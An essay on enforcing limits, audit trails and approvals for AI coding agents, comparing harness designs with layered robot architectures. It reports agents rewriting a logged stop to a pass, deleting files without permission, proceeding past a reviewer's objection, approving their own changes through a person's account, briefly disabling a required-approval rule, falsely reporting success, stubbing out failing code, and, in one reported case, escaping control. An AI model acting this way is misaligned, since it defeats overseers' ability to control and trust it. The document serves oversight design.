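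A cap works only if it counts the activity that repeats. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) notes that an agent can still run indefinitely if no effective limit covers its feedback loop. For example, a cap on one agent's turns won't help if that agent can keep starting new agents, each with a fresh allowance. Enforcing a limit in code also doesn't ensure that the limit is well chosen. According to *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), most limits on repair attempts are arbitrary, and researchers have rarely studied them systematically. The chip-repair agent adjusts its budget to some extent, releasing its last 120 turns only if test results show real progress.

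If a harness can recognise each step, it can enforce the order of steps exactly. Wang and colleagues tried all 16 possible moves between the four states of their released state machine, which accepted the five permitted moves and rejected the other 11. But general-purpose safeguards often don't track order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, report that existing safeguards fail to stop an agent from, for example, opening private data before checking the user's identity.

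Enforcing bounds is harder when a repair agent has a shell, because shell commands are hard to check. One solution is to keep the source files read-only until a test has reproduced the fault. The operating system blocks edits before that point, so the harness doesn't need to interpret the commands.

Scope limits work best when file permissions and an isolated copy of the project enforce them, because these apply to every program the agent runs. A list of permitted commands restricts an agent very little if Python is on it. When CodeScribe blocked one agent's attempt to process a table with the text tool awk, the agent wrote a short Python script to do the same job, though this did no harm. Even with file permissions and an isolated copy, a permitted change to a shared function can alter how the payment code behaves.

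The gap between a rule and its purpose is widest in acceptance. Before ZTE introduced its new harness, 7 of its 12 review-rule files were empty, so every document passed those reviews. In Dhruv and colleagues' experiment, one Fortran file defined names for four number types of different precision. Several agents translated the names as plain integers instead of C++ types. The translation passed every test because the rest of the converted code never used those names.

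## Does a workflow produce a record that can be trusted?

A workflow can produce a record that an auditor can trust, but a fixed order of steps isn't enough. Something other than the agent has to write the record, and the checks it lists have to be able to catch mistakes. The agents that mistranslated the Fortran number types passed every test, so a log of their work would have shown no failures.

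### What an auditor needs to know

Suppose an agent repaired the pagination error in March, and in June the shop discovers that its spreadsheet export has been leaving out a product ever since. An auditor who wants to know how the patch got into the code would ask what someone approved, what the agent ran, which version of which agent ran it, what evidence showed that the patch worked, and who judged that evidence.

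A raw trajectory shows most clearly what the agent ran. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) divides each step of a coding trajectory into the model's logged reasoning, a short statement of what it is doing, the tool call and the tool's output. The auditor can find the test results in the trajectory, but has to work out whether the agent edited the code after the last test. An approval may not appear if somebody gave it on another system, such as the site that hosts the code.

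| Question | In a raw trajectory | What a workflow can add |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone approve? | Only approvals given in the conversation | The exact plan or code version that each approval covers |
| What did the agent run? | Every tool call and its output | The step that each action belonged to |
| Which agent ran it? | Whatever the harness happens to log | Versions of the model, tools and instructions |
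| On what evidence? | Test output, mixed in with everything else | Which tests ran on the final code, and when |
| Who judged the evidence? | The agent's own verdict | The person or program that made the decision |

Much of the right-hand column needs only a better logger. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes one that intercepts tool calls without changing how the agent works. For each action, it stores what the model proposed, which rules the harness checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also stores the information the agent relied on, the agent's software versions, and any other agent that requested the action. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because the format varies between models and some providers may forbid logging it.

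A workflow defines known points where an approval or a test result must exist. If tests must run before submission, an auditor can see when a test run is missing. Without such a rule, a missing entry could mean that the agent had no reason to run the tests.

### Nine features and 247 file checks

Abdo and Brom studied the records of a six-stage workflow for Claude Code. The first four stages produce a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list. In the last two, agents carry out the tasks and archive the documents. The user must approve each of the four documents before the next stage can start, and a reviewer agent checks each one against a fixed list of defects.

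During the work, a main agent called the orchestrator gives each task to a new executor agent, along with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator lists every file in the project folder with its size and time of last change, and compares this inventory with one from the start of the session. If a file that no task declared has changed, the orchestrator is supposed to record the change and stop. Almost all of these rules are instructions in a prompt. The exception is the limit on the reviewer, which has only read-only tools.

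The study covers nine features in seven projects. Four of the features were software, such as an addition to a numerical solver written in Fortran, and five were books or research documents, including the paper that reports the study. The evidence is therefore more about long jobs in general than about software repair. The agents finished 288 of 581 planned tasks and completed five of the nine features.

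The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. The table shows where these changes came from and how often the check led the orchestrator to stop.

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks flagged | Stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| A program that synchronised files with cloud storage | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, usually at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| A verification command that rebuilt some files | 1 | 0 |
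| A syntax check that the executor ran on its own initiative | 1 | 1 |

The rule required a stop in all 11 cases, but the check stopped the work in only four. In another case, the orchestrator logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop remained in the log. The orchestrator checked the next block four minutes later, with no message from the authors in between.

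Abdo and Brom read all 247 entries and also found undeclared changes that the 11 flags had missed, in checks that the orchestrator had marked as clean. For example, the orchestrator had deleted the synchronisation program's files without permission. At least three times, it took a new starting inventory that already included changes made outside any task, so later checks couldn't detect them.

The record's main weakness is that the same model ran the check, judged the result and wrote the log. The executor seems to have kept to its files, with only one undeclared change in the project folder. But the count could also be low because the orchestrator applied the check too loosely. Nobody can repeat the individual checks to find out, because the system saved inventories only for whole sessions.

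The check also had gaps. Once a task had declared a file, the check treated later changes to that file in the same session as legitimate, whoever made them. An author's edit to a book chapter went unnoticed this way.

Abdo and Brom acknowledge the study's limits. They designed the workflow, and all the projects were their own. Claude Code analysed its own logs, and no second person coded the data. There was also no control group, so they can't say whether the declared file lists kept the executor within bounds or whether it would have behaved just as well without them.

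The record had a more modest use in letting agents resume interrupted work. One book project spanned eight sessions in fifteen days. To fix the weaknesses, Abdo and Brom suggest having ordinary code run the check, compare the files' contents and impose a stop that the model can't override or rewrite, but they haven't tested this.

### A three-entry hash chain

A hash-chained log makes entries like the logged stop harder to rewrite. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and the function is designed to prevent anyone from finding two texts with the same fingerprint.

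*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple chain in which each hash covers its entry and the previous hash. If eᵢ is the text of entry i and H is the hash function, then hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁). The first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of an earlier hash. Here is a log of a bad repair, with made-up hashes of four characters instead of the usual 64.

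| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewer approves the plan | GENESIS | 4c1a |
| 2 | Two tests fail on the patch | 4c1a | 9e07 |
| 3 | Agent submits the patch | 9e07 | b352 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "All tests pass". A verifier recalculates its hash, gets 71fd instead of 9e07, and reports the change. If the forger also replaces 9e07 with 71fd in entry 2, entry 3 still contains the old value. The forger can also update entry 3, which changes that entry's hash from b352 to, say, 20c8. The chain is now consistent, and a verifier can detect the forgery only if someone has kept a copy of b352. The harness therefore has to send the latest hash somewhere the agent can't write.

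Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. The chain alone detected edits and deletions at every position except the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. A separate hash for each batch of 100 events exposed those changes too. To detect a complete alternative history, they had to publish hashes on a public blockchain, though they think storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for disputes inside one organisation.

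Another option is to calculate the hashes with a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a keyed chain exposed all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries. This protection fails against a forger who has the key, such as an agent that can read the file containing it.

These logs add little running time and take little storage. The full version of Agent Flight Recorder typically added 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that a run with a thousand recorded events needs about half a megabyte, plus storage for the full tool outputs.

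A hash chain protects an entry only after the recorder has written it. It can't show that the entry was true or that the recorder saw every action. In Abdo and Brom's projects, a chain with a protected copy of its latest hash would have exposed a rewritten stop entry, but it would also have preserved every entry in which the orchestrator had marked an undeclared change as clean.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a system that combines a log with gates that run in ordinary code. The software prevents a phase from starting before the previous one has ended. It also prevents a phase from ending if a required review is missing, or if agents changed files and the security scan isn't clean. A separate trace links each requirement to the files that implement it and the tests that verify it.

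Madatha tested the controls with 45 deliberate violations: 10 altered files, 15 agents with forbidden tools, and 20 forbidden commands or file paths. The software caught them all. Madatha cautions that this confirms only that each detector works on inputs made to trigger it. Whether the system helps developers remains untested.

The paper doesn't report a test of tampering with the log, though one would be useful. Madatha calls the log hash-chained, but the verification code printed in the paper checks each line's hash separately, which would catch a careless edit but not a deleted line.

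The trace also depends on the agent to declare which files belong to which requirement. If it doesn't, a later comparison with the actual changes produces a warning, but only after the edit has been made. This is still better than Abdo and Brom's arrangement, because code makes the comparison and the agent can't explain away the result.

### Approvals for one exact version

An approval is weak evidence if the work changed afterwards. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to Anthropic's guide of the same name) describes a system that ties each approval to one version. The system treats an approval as a receipt that lists who gave it, the action, item and version it covers, and whether the system has already used it. The receipt is valid only if the person has the authority, every detail matches the current situation, and it is unused and unexpired.

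In the pagination repair, a reviewer might approve commit A for testing. If the agent then notices the broken export and changes two more lines, it creates commit B. The approval and test results for A don't apply to B, even if the proposed change keeps the same title and description. Likewise, permission to carry out version 1 of a plan doesn't cover version 2.

The system also requires exact wording. At MewDesign, where all four authors work, someone replied to a plan with the approval phrase and some extra text. The system rejected the reply and waited two hours for an exact one. The delay is a drawback, but one of Abdo and Brom's projects shows the danger of accepting less exact replies. Their orchestrator asked whether to replace the figures in a chapter, received an ambiguous answer, and treated it as consent. Abdo and Brom later ordered it to undo the replacement.

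The evidence from MewDesign is thin. Pang and colleagues examined 50 records attached to 26 work items, all created within three days in July 2026. Five code changes reached the stage where the system locks one version for testing. Three went on to a test release and two stopped. In one case, a new commit arrived after approval, and the system blocked reuse of the old approval and test results.

That single refusal shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it fails. The researchers didn't deliberately interrupt the system or try to bypass it. Software checks the version numbers, but written instructions enforce some of the limits on what each agent may do. The code could also change between the check and the action.

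Another proposed safeguard is a separate auditor that can read the record but not change it. ZTE's harness has one that grades each finished run. Wang and colleagues also withhold an agent's reasoning from the component that verifies the document the agent produced. Their figures for completed jobs don't measure how accurate the auditor's grades are.

Read-only access prevents an auditor from altering the evidence, but the audited agent may still influence what the auditor reads. In Abdo and Brom's study, 39 of the 81 recorded prompts to the reviewer included extra text from the orchestrator, such as claims that it had fixed earlier problems. The reviewer reported at least one blocking problem in 15 of 20 documents on its first review, though nobody confirmed that the problems were real.

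An auditor also needs the power to stop work. When the orchestrator added the tasks for replacing the figures, the reviewer reported that nobody had approved them. The orchestrator edited the tasks and started them within two minutes, without asking the authors or the reviewer again. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a review as advisory if work can continue after a rejection, and reserves "effective gate" for a review that can change what happens next.

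### Empty checks and borrowed accounts

Sceptics object that a workflow can make a poor process look orderly. At ZTE, for example, 7 of the 12 sets of review rules were empty files. Wang and colleagues point out that an empty file was indistinguishable from a passed review. An auditor who read only the results would have seen a full set of approvals.

Jarmak separates two questions that can be confused when a check passes: whether the check ran properly on the right version, and whether it can distinguish good work from bad. A reader can answer the first from a log that records the code version, the check version and the environment. Answering the second requires testing the check itself. A repair harness can do this as Agentless does, by running the new test on the unrepaired code, where it should fail. It can also count the rules or tests that ran and treat zero as a failure.

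Approval can become a formality as well. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined 12 weeks of work at Bashi AI, a financial technology startup where Manji is the technical lead. Manji attributes 657 of the company's 786 accepted code changes to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit sign of an agent's work, and Manji inferred the rest from the accounts that opened them. The agents worked through the developers' own GitHub accounts.

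From 3 October 2026, GitHub accepted a change into the main code only if someone other than its author had approved it and the required tests had passed. Manji rechecked both conditions using GitHub's records, and all 263 changes up to 16 October met them on the exact version accepted. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also carried signs of an agent's work, so agents may have both written and approved changes that GitHub recorded as the work of two people.

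This doesn't prove that nobody examined those 71 changes. Manji made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, but didn't record which, so that information is lost. A hash chain over GitHub's records wouldn't have preserved it.

The record had other gaps and errors. An engineer approved two changes on the condition that a misleading figure would be fixed. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. On 1 October, a script logged four changes as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and no test of the fourth had started before the company accepted it. The script had read an overall status instead of the result of the required test.

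The shared account also let agents turn off the gate. In late September, one script set the number of required approvals to zero, accepted a change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from named people, and letting only people change the settings. Bashi AI hadn't tried any of these measures by the end of the study.

The study covers one small company, and its author directed the agents. Even so, the 71 approvals are strong evidence that an account name does not prove a person made the decision. MewDesign had the same problem because its agents also wrote to GitHub through a person's account.

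### Reading the trajectory afterwards

Supporters of self-directed agents can argue that it's better to record everything and investigate later, because a workflow's log contains only what its designer thought to record, while a full trajectory also includes events nobody expected. *AgentLens* (2026) makes this case for evaluating coding agents. An agent can take a shortcut, skip a required test or misreport the final state and still pass a check, but its trajectory shows what it did.

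Manji's study supports the argument, because GitHub's records showed 71 valid approvals and only the saved agent sessions showed that agents had submitted them. Abdo and Brom likewise used a full transcript to reconstruct the orchestrator's attempt to rewrite its stop. In both cases, though, the sessions or transcript were most informative when the researchers could compare them with the formal record.

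Reading trajectories takes a lot of work. Wang, Xie and Huo collected 102 failed coding runs, which averaged 52 steps and nearly 290,000 characters, about three quarters of them tool output. They looked for the earliest step in each run where a different action by the agent would have let the run succeed. Two experienced developers labelled this step separately and agreed well but not perfectly.

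Their automated investigator hides tool output that looks irrelevant and retrieves it when needed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it identified the exact step in 52% of runs and came within three steps in 66%. The best of four other models reached 56% and 71%. Newer models may do better, but at these rates an automated diagnosis is only a lead for a human investigator to check.

Each diagnosis used 138,000 tokens on average. With the same model, Claude Code used a median of 179,000 tokens for a successful repair in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that investigating a repair can use nearly as many tokens as making one.

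The auditor of a bad patch may also have a harder job than the automated investigator, which starts with the test that failed. Every run in the collection had exactly one failed test. If a patch passed all its tests and broke something months later, the auditor has no failed test to start from.

Simpler questions are much cheaper to answer. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) reports that models can label the behaviour in a trajectory for less than four cents, and estimates that the same work costs $3.33 when a person does it, assuming eight minutes at $25 an hour. A team could afford to have a model check every run for edited test files or a missing final test.

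People may still have to confirm what the model finds. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 trajectories with over 63,000 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels because labeling everything by hand would have cost too much. Two people then read each failed run in full and chose the final labels. AgentLens's developers found such reading exhausting and error-prone. In their informal trials, a model agreed with human reviewers at least as often as the reviewers agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that the model or the reviewers were right.

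Trajectories can also disappear. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji had none for most of the first eight weeks, and the other engineers' sessions weren't available at all. An auditor investigating a March repair in June would find no transcript unless the harness had stored a copy elsewhere.

For most repairs, the agent could reasonably choose its own steps while code outside its control writes a few chained entries. These would identify the approved version, which tests ran on it and how many, and the person or program that accepted the result. An auditor could check those entries for every repair and open the full trajectory for a random sample and for any repair that later caused problems. This requires a fixed order only at the end, where the tests and the approval have to cover the version the agent submits.

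## Where the comparison with robots fails

Keeping the log and the final gate outside the agent's control splits a repair system into parts with different powers, much as roboticists split robots into layers. Several recent authors draw this comparison. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, lists 3T among the hybrid designs that were normal for complex robots and software agents by the 1990s, and thinks many modern AI agents follow the same layered approach without naming it. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, calls hybrids the most practical template for agents built on generative models.

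The robot designs relied on conditions that software repair often doesn't meet. The robots worked in a world that changed quickly, chose from known actions, and had layers that worked in different ways. Their designers could usually measure failure, and their planners couldn't rewrite the safety code.

### A repository that waits

Gat separated planning from control because planning was slow compared with the changes around the robot. Language models haven't removed this problem. *TypeGo* (Chen, Schott and Zhong, 2026) describes a four-legged robot whose reflex layer checks its rules 100 times a second, while two of its language-model planners run once every two seconds. At one metre per second, the robot would move one centimetre between reflex checks and two metres between runs of these planners. Without the reflexes, it could walk into someone before the planners ran again.

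A repair agent rarely faces this danger, because the code usually stays the same while the model decides what to do. Gat describes the deliberator's key feature as the robot's ability to switch behaviour several times while the deliberator computes a result. In an ordinary agent loop, nothing happens during that time because the harness waits for the model. By this definition, a repair agent has no deliberator, only a slow controller with a planner inside it. Gat accepted this design in principle for a world that changed slowly enough.

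This arrangement can avoid the mistakes of sense-plan-act robots because the agent sees the result of each step before it chooses the next. Chen and colleagues tested the difference by sending their robot to a hallway and blocking the path. A planner that wrote one complete plan at the start failed all ten trials. TypeGo recognised the blockage and reported it in eight trials, and a planner that chose one step at a time did so in seven.

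The complete plan did best on another task, photographing a chair in the hallway. It succeeded in nine of ten trials, while the other two planners succeeded in six each because they tended to inspect chairs already in view. The gap could be chance, but a repair agent makes a similar mistake when it settles for the first suspicious line it finds.

Some repairs are time-sensitive. Google's FlowAgent has to finish before the developer edits the code again, and a runaway test can fill a disk while the model is still generating its next action. A time limit or a disk quota can handle these cases without a robot's full set of control layers.

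Gat's other main reason for layers, that stored information goes out of date, still applies. When an agent edits a file, its earlier notes about that file become wrong, and a test result becomes irrelevant after the next patch. A repair harness therefore has less need for a fast layer that runs alongside the planner, but it still needs code that rechecks facts before the agent relies on them.

### Known skills and an open shell

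A robot's sequencer chooses from procedures already written for it. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical Agentic AI* that older robot software relied on this. If a plan included picking up a red cup, the robot had a procedure for picking things up, even if the attempt might fail. A language model can instead write a step such as "Carefully organize the workspace", which matches nothing the robot can do.

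A harness can check a robot's plan against a list of a dozen skills. It can't check shell commands this way, because a shell can run nearly any program the model writes, including one that deletes the project, and nobody can list every program a model might write.

One solution is to return to a fixed list of allowed actions. Liu and colleagues had a model plan for two pairs of robots. They tested a drone and a wheeled rover in simulation, and a humanoid and a four-legged robot mostly through mock interfaces. In the full system, ordinary code called the orchestrator checks each action just before it starts. The robot must have the skill and be ready to use it, the inputs must be valid, and the action must be the next one in the approved plan.

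Each pair faced 20 scenarios, eight of which included a deliberate fault such as an unavailable robot. The table shows the share of actions that were invalid but were carried out.

| Information given to the model | Checks before each action | Drone and rover | Humanoid and four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skills nor rules | No | 53% | 94% |
| List of skills | No | 23% | 29% |
| Skills and workflow rules | No | 23% | 26% |
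| Skills and workflow rules | Yes | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows used the same prompt. To rule out differences between plans, the researchers also ran identical plans for the second pair with and without the checks. Without the checks, 9 of 35 actions were invalid and went ahead, compared with none when the checks were on.

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the orchestrator checks for the same kinds of fault that the researchers counted. The third row is more informative, because it shows that telling the model the workflow rules barely helped once it had a list of skills. Some of the information the model needed didn't exist when it made its plan. When the drone sent a corrupted position for the person it had found, the model inferred an approximate position from the surrounding text and tried to send the rover there.

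Giving the model more information also made some mistakes harder to detect. One request was to carry a red cube to a rooftop helipad, which wasn't among the robots' known locations. When the model had only the list of skills, it kept the helipad in its plan, where a simple check of place names would find it. With the full information, it replaced the helipad with a valid drop-off point. The orchestrator caught the substitution because it also checks that the plan keeps the places and objects the user named. Similarly, if a bug report named a file that no longer existed, a repair agent could patch one with a similar name.

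A fixed list of skills would limit a repair agent more than it limits a robot. TypeGo's planners can use only skills that developers have written and verified. Under that rule, a repair agent couldn't write its own search scripts, which Claude Code could do in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Botti considers the ability to break down arbitrary instructions a real advance over older agents, which had only a fixed library of plans.

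A better compromise is to give the agent an open shell inside an isolated copy of the project, with a gate that lets only a few approved tools reach anything outside. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the gate in their own system guarantees only the conditions it checks. A patch can pass such a gate and still be wrong, just as a robot can drop the cube after its grasp is approved.

### The same model in every layer

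The layers of Gat's robot Alfred used very different methods. The controller steered by sonar, while the deliberator searched a map, so a bug in the search was unlikely to make the controller misread a wall.

In a repair system, one model may write the plan, the patch and the review. Even TypeGo uses GPT-5.4 in all its planning layers, apart from a faster model for the first action, and only its reflex layer runs without a model. The planning layers differ in speed and in the information they receive, but a weakness in GPT-5.4 can affect them all.

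A separate review layer catches fewer errors if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a model misreads 10% of bug reports and writes a bad patch each time. A reviewer that catches 80% of the bad patches would leave 2% of all repairs wrong. A second copy of the same model might misread most of the same reports and catch only 20% of the bad patches, which would leave 8% of all repairs wrong.

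Giving the copies different information can reduce the problem, and so can using tests from separate attempts, which helped Kozuchi Agent. Checking with a compiler, a file comparison or the project's existing tests is safer, because these checks don't depend on the model's reading of the bug report. A harness that uses them restores much of the variety that robot layers had.

### Failures that go unnoticed

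Gat's rule of cognizant failure requires each component to detect when it has failed. Claude Code broke this rule in Xu and colleagues' experiment when it falsely reported success three times.

Robots didn't detect their failures automatically either. Their designers had to find something to measure, such as the motor current that revealed Alfred's collisions. A repair harness can likewise run the tests itself instead of using the model's assessment of its repair.

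The comparison is weaker when nothing measures the right property. Tests can show that a crash has stopped, but they often can't show that its cause is gone. A repair agent without a test for the reported fault may need a person's help, just as the robot Alfred needed a person to detect the coffeepot. But Alfred's designer knew exactly what the robot couldn't detect, while a repair team may not know what its tests miss.

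### Plans that the model writes as code

In May 2026 Claude Code gained dynamic workflows, in which the model writes its plan as a program. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains how they work:

1. The user asks for a workflow, or turns on a setting that lets Claude decide when a task needs one.
2. Claude writes a JavaScript script. One command in it starts a subagent, which is another instance of a model with its own task and context window. Other commands start a subagent for each item in a list or run several at once.
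3. Depending on the permission settings, Claude Code shows the user the planned phases and offers the full script to read before the run starts.
4. A separate program, the runtime, executes the script. The script can't open files or run commands, so the subagents do all of that work under the user's permission rules.
5. The script stores the subagents' results, uses them to decide what to start next, and returns only the final answer to the main conversation.

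For the pagination error, a script might start one subagent to reproduce the fault and three to examine the catalogue, the web page and the spreadsheet export. It could then pass their findings to another subagent to write the patch, and start two more to check it for mistakes.

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives three reasons for working this way. In a long session, Claude may stop early, for example after dealing with 35 of 50 items in a security review. It tends to prefer its own results when it judges them. It can also lose track of the goal over many turns, especially when a summary leaves out a restriction.

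The design is best at preventing early stopping, because a loop in the script starts an agent for each of the 50 items even if a model would have stopped at the 35th. Each agent could still do its item badly. Separate reviewers should be less biased toward the result because they haven't seen the reasoning behind it, but they may still miss the same kinds of errors as the model.

How well a workflow keeps subagents from losing the goal depends on the script. Each subagent starts with a short statement of its task, so it has less history to lose track of. But if Claude leaves "leave the payment code alone" out of the script, no subagent will receive that instruction. Anthropic doesn't measure how much workflows reduce any of the three problems, and it warns that they can use many more tokens. It thinks most ordinary coding tasks don't need a panel of five reviewers.

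This only partly resembles a three-layer robot. Claude plans, the script does the sequencer's job, and the subagents do the controller's. Subagents are short-lived, which fits Gat's rule that a controller should store little and discard it soon. But a robot's controller is its simplest and most predictable layer, with a fixed time limit for each round of calculation. A subagent is a language model that can run for many minutes and use a shell, so the bottom layer is as hard to predict as the top one.

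### Porting Bun to Rust

The largest published example is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port, which was meant to prevent recurring memory errors, many of which the Rust compiler rejects. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. A port isn't a repair task, but much of the work was similar, including fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and hundreds of failing test files.

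The original had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner ran about 50 dynamic workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Claude working at once. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or fixed code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning. Another agent then applied their corrections. Sumner tried this process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

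The agents soon interfered with each other's work. One ran a command that set aside all unsaved changes in the shared folder, and another ran one that discarded them. The code no longer stayed the same while a model worked out its next step, because other agents were changing it. Sumner had Claude edit the workflow to ban such commands and split the work among four copies of the project.

Instructions were enough to fix that problem and a second one, in which Claude, told to make the code compile, replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. But some of Bun's tests start thousands of processes or write gigabytes to disk, and they needed stronger isolation than an instruction could provide. Sumner had the operating system limit memory and processor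 use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Bun had an unusually strong acceptance check. Its tests contain over a million assertions and are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. The port passed all of them on six platforms before Sumner merged it. Nobody had skipped or deleted any tests, and Sumner checked by hand that they were running.

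Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, the code inside one kind of check always runs. Rust removes the equivalent check from released versions, and in one place this also removed a call that kept Bun's development server up to date. The mistake was easy to miss because debug builds still worked, and neither the two reviewers nor the tests caught it, as one would expect if the writer and reviewers shared an assumption.

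The port was a success. By the time of Sumner's account, the new version had fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release, and Claude Code was already running on it. The work cost about $165,000 at standard prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand.

The port shows that model-written workflows can organise an enormous job, but it doesn't show how much the workflows contributed, because Sumner didn't try the port without them. A person who knew the code also watched the runs for most of the 11 days and had Claude change the workflows when they went wrong. A team with weaker tests or less supervision should expect more mistakes.

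### What stays fixed while the script runs

The model writes the script for a dynamic workflow, so the workflow isn't fixed in the usual sense. But the runtime follows the script as written, so a subagent can't skip the review stage. The table shows what limits a run and who can change those limits.

| Limit | Where it comes from | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | The script | The user or Claude, by editing it and starting the workflow again |
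| Condition for finishing | The script | The same |
| Tools and files | Permission rules | The user or their organisation |
| 1,000 agents per run | The runtime | Neither the script nor the subagents |
| Intended number of agents | A guideline sent to Claude | The user, although Claude can exceed it |

The last two rows also show the difference between enforced and advisory limits. The runtime stops a script that tries to start too many agents. The guideline is fewer than ten agents by default on most plans, but Anthropic describes it as advice, so a request that needs more can override it.

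The user can edit the script and ask Claude to run the new version. Subagents that finished before the first change keep their results, and every later one runs again. Claude can also write a new script, so the order of steps may change during a repair even if it is stable within each run.

Script approval is a weaker limit than it may seem. In the more cautious permission modes, the user has to approve every script Claude writes for a task. In automatic mode, one approval covers all later launches, and if the user has let Claude decide when to use workflows, even the first launch needs no approval. A run can't pause for general instructions, so a user who wants to approve each stage has to run each stage as a separate workflow.

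Anthropic limits the authority of a script. In automatic mode, a classifier reviews the subagents' actions and doesn't treat the script's instructions to them as requests from the user. Otherwise, Claude could use a script to authorize its own subagents to do something the user never requested.

A script can also hide failures. In one of Anthropic's examples, a subagent audits each file for missing security checks. If a subagent fails completely, it returns an empty result, which the script removes from the final list. Someone who read only that list couldn't tell a file whose audit failed from one that the script never included. A safer script would list every failed audit. The runtime handles overlong lists better, because it rejects a list of over 4,096 items with an error instead of silently dropping the extra items.

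### A planner that can reach its guard

Alfred's safety routine ran at all times, whatever the planner was doing. The two ran on separate computers connected by a serial cable. The planner could only search a map, so it could not rewrite the code that stopped the robot.

In software repair, the guard may be a settings file, a test or a permission on the same machine as the project, and an agent with a shell works on the same kinds of things. One example is the script that briefly switched off Bashi AI's approval rule.

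In a more serious case in July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI says that five agents also changed evaluation settings on its research computers, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026). These agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so the case doesn't show how often an ordinary repair agent would do something similar. It does show that a designer can't assume a capable planner won't tamper with its guard.

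Defenders of the robot comparison can reply that designers have always had to build the separation. A robot planner with write access to the controller's files could also disable it. TypeGo already has a language model write the code for its reflexes. A user can ask the robot to step back half a metre whenever something comes within 20 centimetres. The model turns this request into code ahead of time, using only approved skills, and the reflex then runs without a model.

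A repair team can copy the useful part of this arrangement. A model could help write a gate before the repair starts, and a person could review it. The gate would then run under a separate account or on a separate machine, with settings that the repair agent can't change. This restores the separation that the robot has, but only as long as the permissions keep the agent from changing the gate.

### Checking a plan and then freezing it

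The best defence of the comparison is that robot planners also wrote their own plans. In 3T and Remote Agent, the planner produced new steps while the robot was working, and simpler code carried them out. A model that writes a workflow does much the same. The important question is whether something other than the model can check the plan and make the model follow it.

Liu and colleagues' orchestrator checks the whole plan before the robots move and lets the model correct it once. It then accepts only the next approved step, after checking again that the robot is ready. Nowaczyk describes a similar process as a commitment, in which the system follows the plan it has adopted until a defined trigger, such as new evidence or a failed condition, makes it reconsider.

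The language a plan is written in affects how much the check can establish. Gat compares two ways of programming a sequencer. A restricted language such as RAPs suits an automatic planner. A full programming language with extra commands is more convenient and easier to extend, but harder to analyse. Claude Code's scripts are closer to the second, but they can't open files, run commands or load other code, so a reviewer can concentrate on which agents a script starts and what instructions they receive.

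Code could check a script like this for some useful properties, such as whether a testing step always follows the last edit. But the script can't run commands, so it has to ask a subagent to run the tests and report the result. The script can require the report to contain "passed" or "failed", but it can't ensure that the answer is true. A dynamic workflow can therefore enforce the order of editing and testing, but it still relies on a model for the test result. The final test run needs to happen outside the workflow, as Bun's did on its separate testing service.

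Freezing a plan can also end a task too early. If an approved step fails, Liu and colleagues' orchestrator stops the mission and reports the failure, whereas Gat's sequencer would try another method. Stopping is sensible when a robot might drop something on a person. But in an isolated copy of a project, where the harness can undo nearly everything, stopping would often abandon a repair that one more attempt could finish.

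A repair system could freeze each version of the plan and still let the model replace it. If the first pagination patch breaks the spreadsheet export, for example, the model can propose a new plan, which goes through the same check before any work starts. The designer has to decide in advance which results end a plan and which part of the system can end it. Nowaczyk thinks hybrid systems usually fail because authority is unclear or rules for handing over control are missing, rather than because either layer is faulty.
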